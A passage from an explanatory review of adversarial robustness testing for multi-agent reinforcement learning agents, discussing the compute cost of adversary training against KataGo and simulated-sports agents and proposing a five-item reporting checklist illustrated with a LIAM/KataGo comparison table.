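The computing needed for such tests varies widely, though researchers might still object that it is too much and that the tests can never cover every opponent. Each adversary in the simulated sports took about eight hours to train on four processor cores, while the ring adversary took over 2,200 days of GPU time. Both took much less computing than training the victim. The computing adds up when the attack is repeated. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as retraining KataGo to resist them.

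Searches that take less compute can find some weaknesses first. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for a varied collection of situations where an agent performs badly, without training an adversary. This can show a designer what to fix, though these weaknesses matter only if a real opponent could bring those situations about.

The second objection is correct, and a failed attack can be especially misleading. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the program it was meant to beat. Tseng and colleagues think these adversaries got stuck during training, because the final adversary later beat those programs.

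An incomplete test can support a limited claim, such as "no adversary trained with 10% of the computing used to train the agent won more than 5% of 1,000 games". Other researchers can try to refute that claim with a larger budget or a better attack, whereas a score against familiar opponents gives them no such claim to refute. The attacker's access also matters. Allowing unlimited games against a frozen copy of the agent is realistic for a downloadable program, but would overstate an attacker's access to a bank's private trading system.

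### What a paper should report

A paper that claims its agent is robust to other agents could report five things:

1. **What the method reads in training.** This includes opponents' parameters, observations, actions and rewards, and the global state. If stand-in opponents supplied the data, the paper should describe them.
2. **What the agent reads at deployment.** An agent that keeps learning should have separate entries for choosing actions and for updating. Lee and colleagues' description of what each shaping method uses is a good model.
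3. **How the opponents learn.** The paper should give their learning rules and how often they update, and identify any rules that appeared only in the test.
4. **What the opponents know about the agent.** They may see only its actions, have a copy to practise against, or be able to read its parameters.
5. **How the agent does against an opponent trained after it is fixed.** The result needs the adversary's training budget, the number of attempts and games, and the score of an ordinary opponent for comparison.

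For the last item, if the agent learns during deployment, the tester should fix the agent's learning rule but let the agent keep updating, as Lee and colleagues did when they trained exploiters against DUOS. Outside zero-sum games, the paper should also say whether the adversary maximises its own reward or minimises the agent's. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because a driver willing to crash can hurt even the best driving policy.

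Here is how the list would look for LIAM and for KataGo in Wang and colleagues' test:

| | LIAM | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Read in training | Its own and its opponents' observations and actions | The whole board, which both players see |
| Read at deployment | Its own observations and actions | The whole board |
| How opponents learn | They do not: the same ten fixed policies in training and testing | Self-play in training; in the test, an adversary that had finished learning |
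| What opponents know about the agent | Nothing in advance | How its network responds to any position |
| Result against an opponent trained afterwards | Not tested | Lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits |

KataGo used no privileged information about its opponents and still lost, so good answers to the first two items cannot replace the last.
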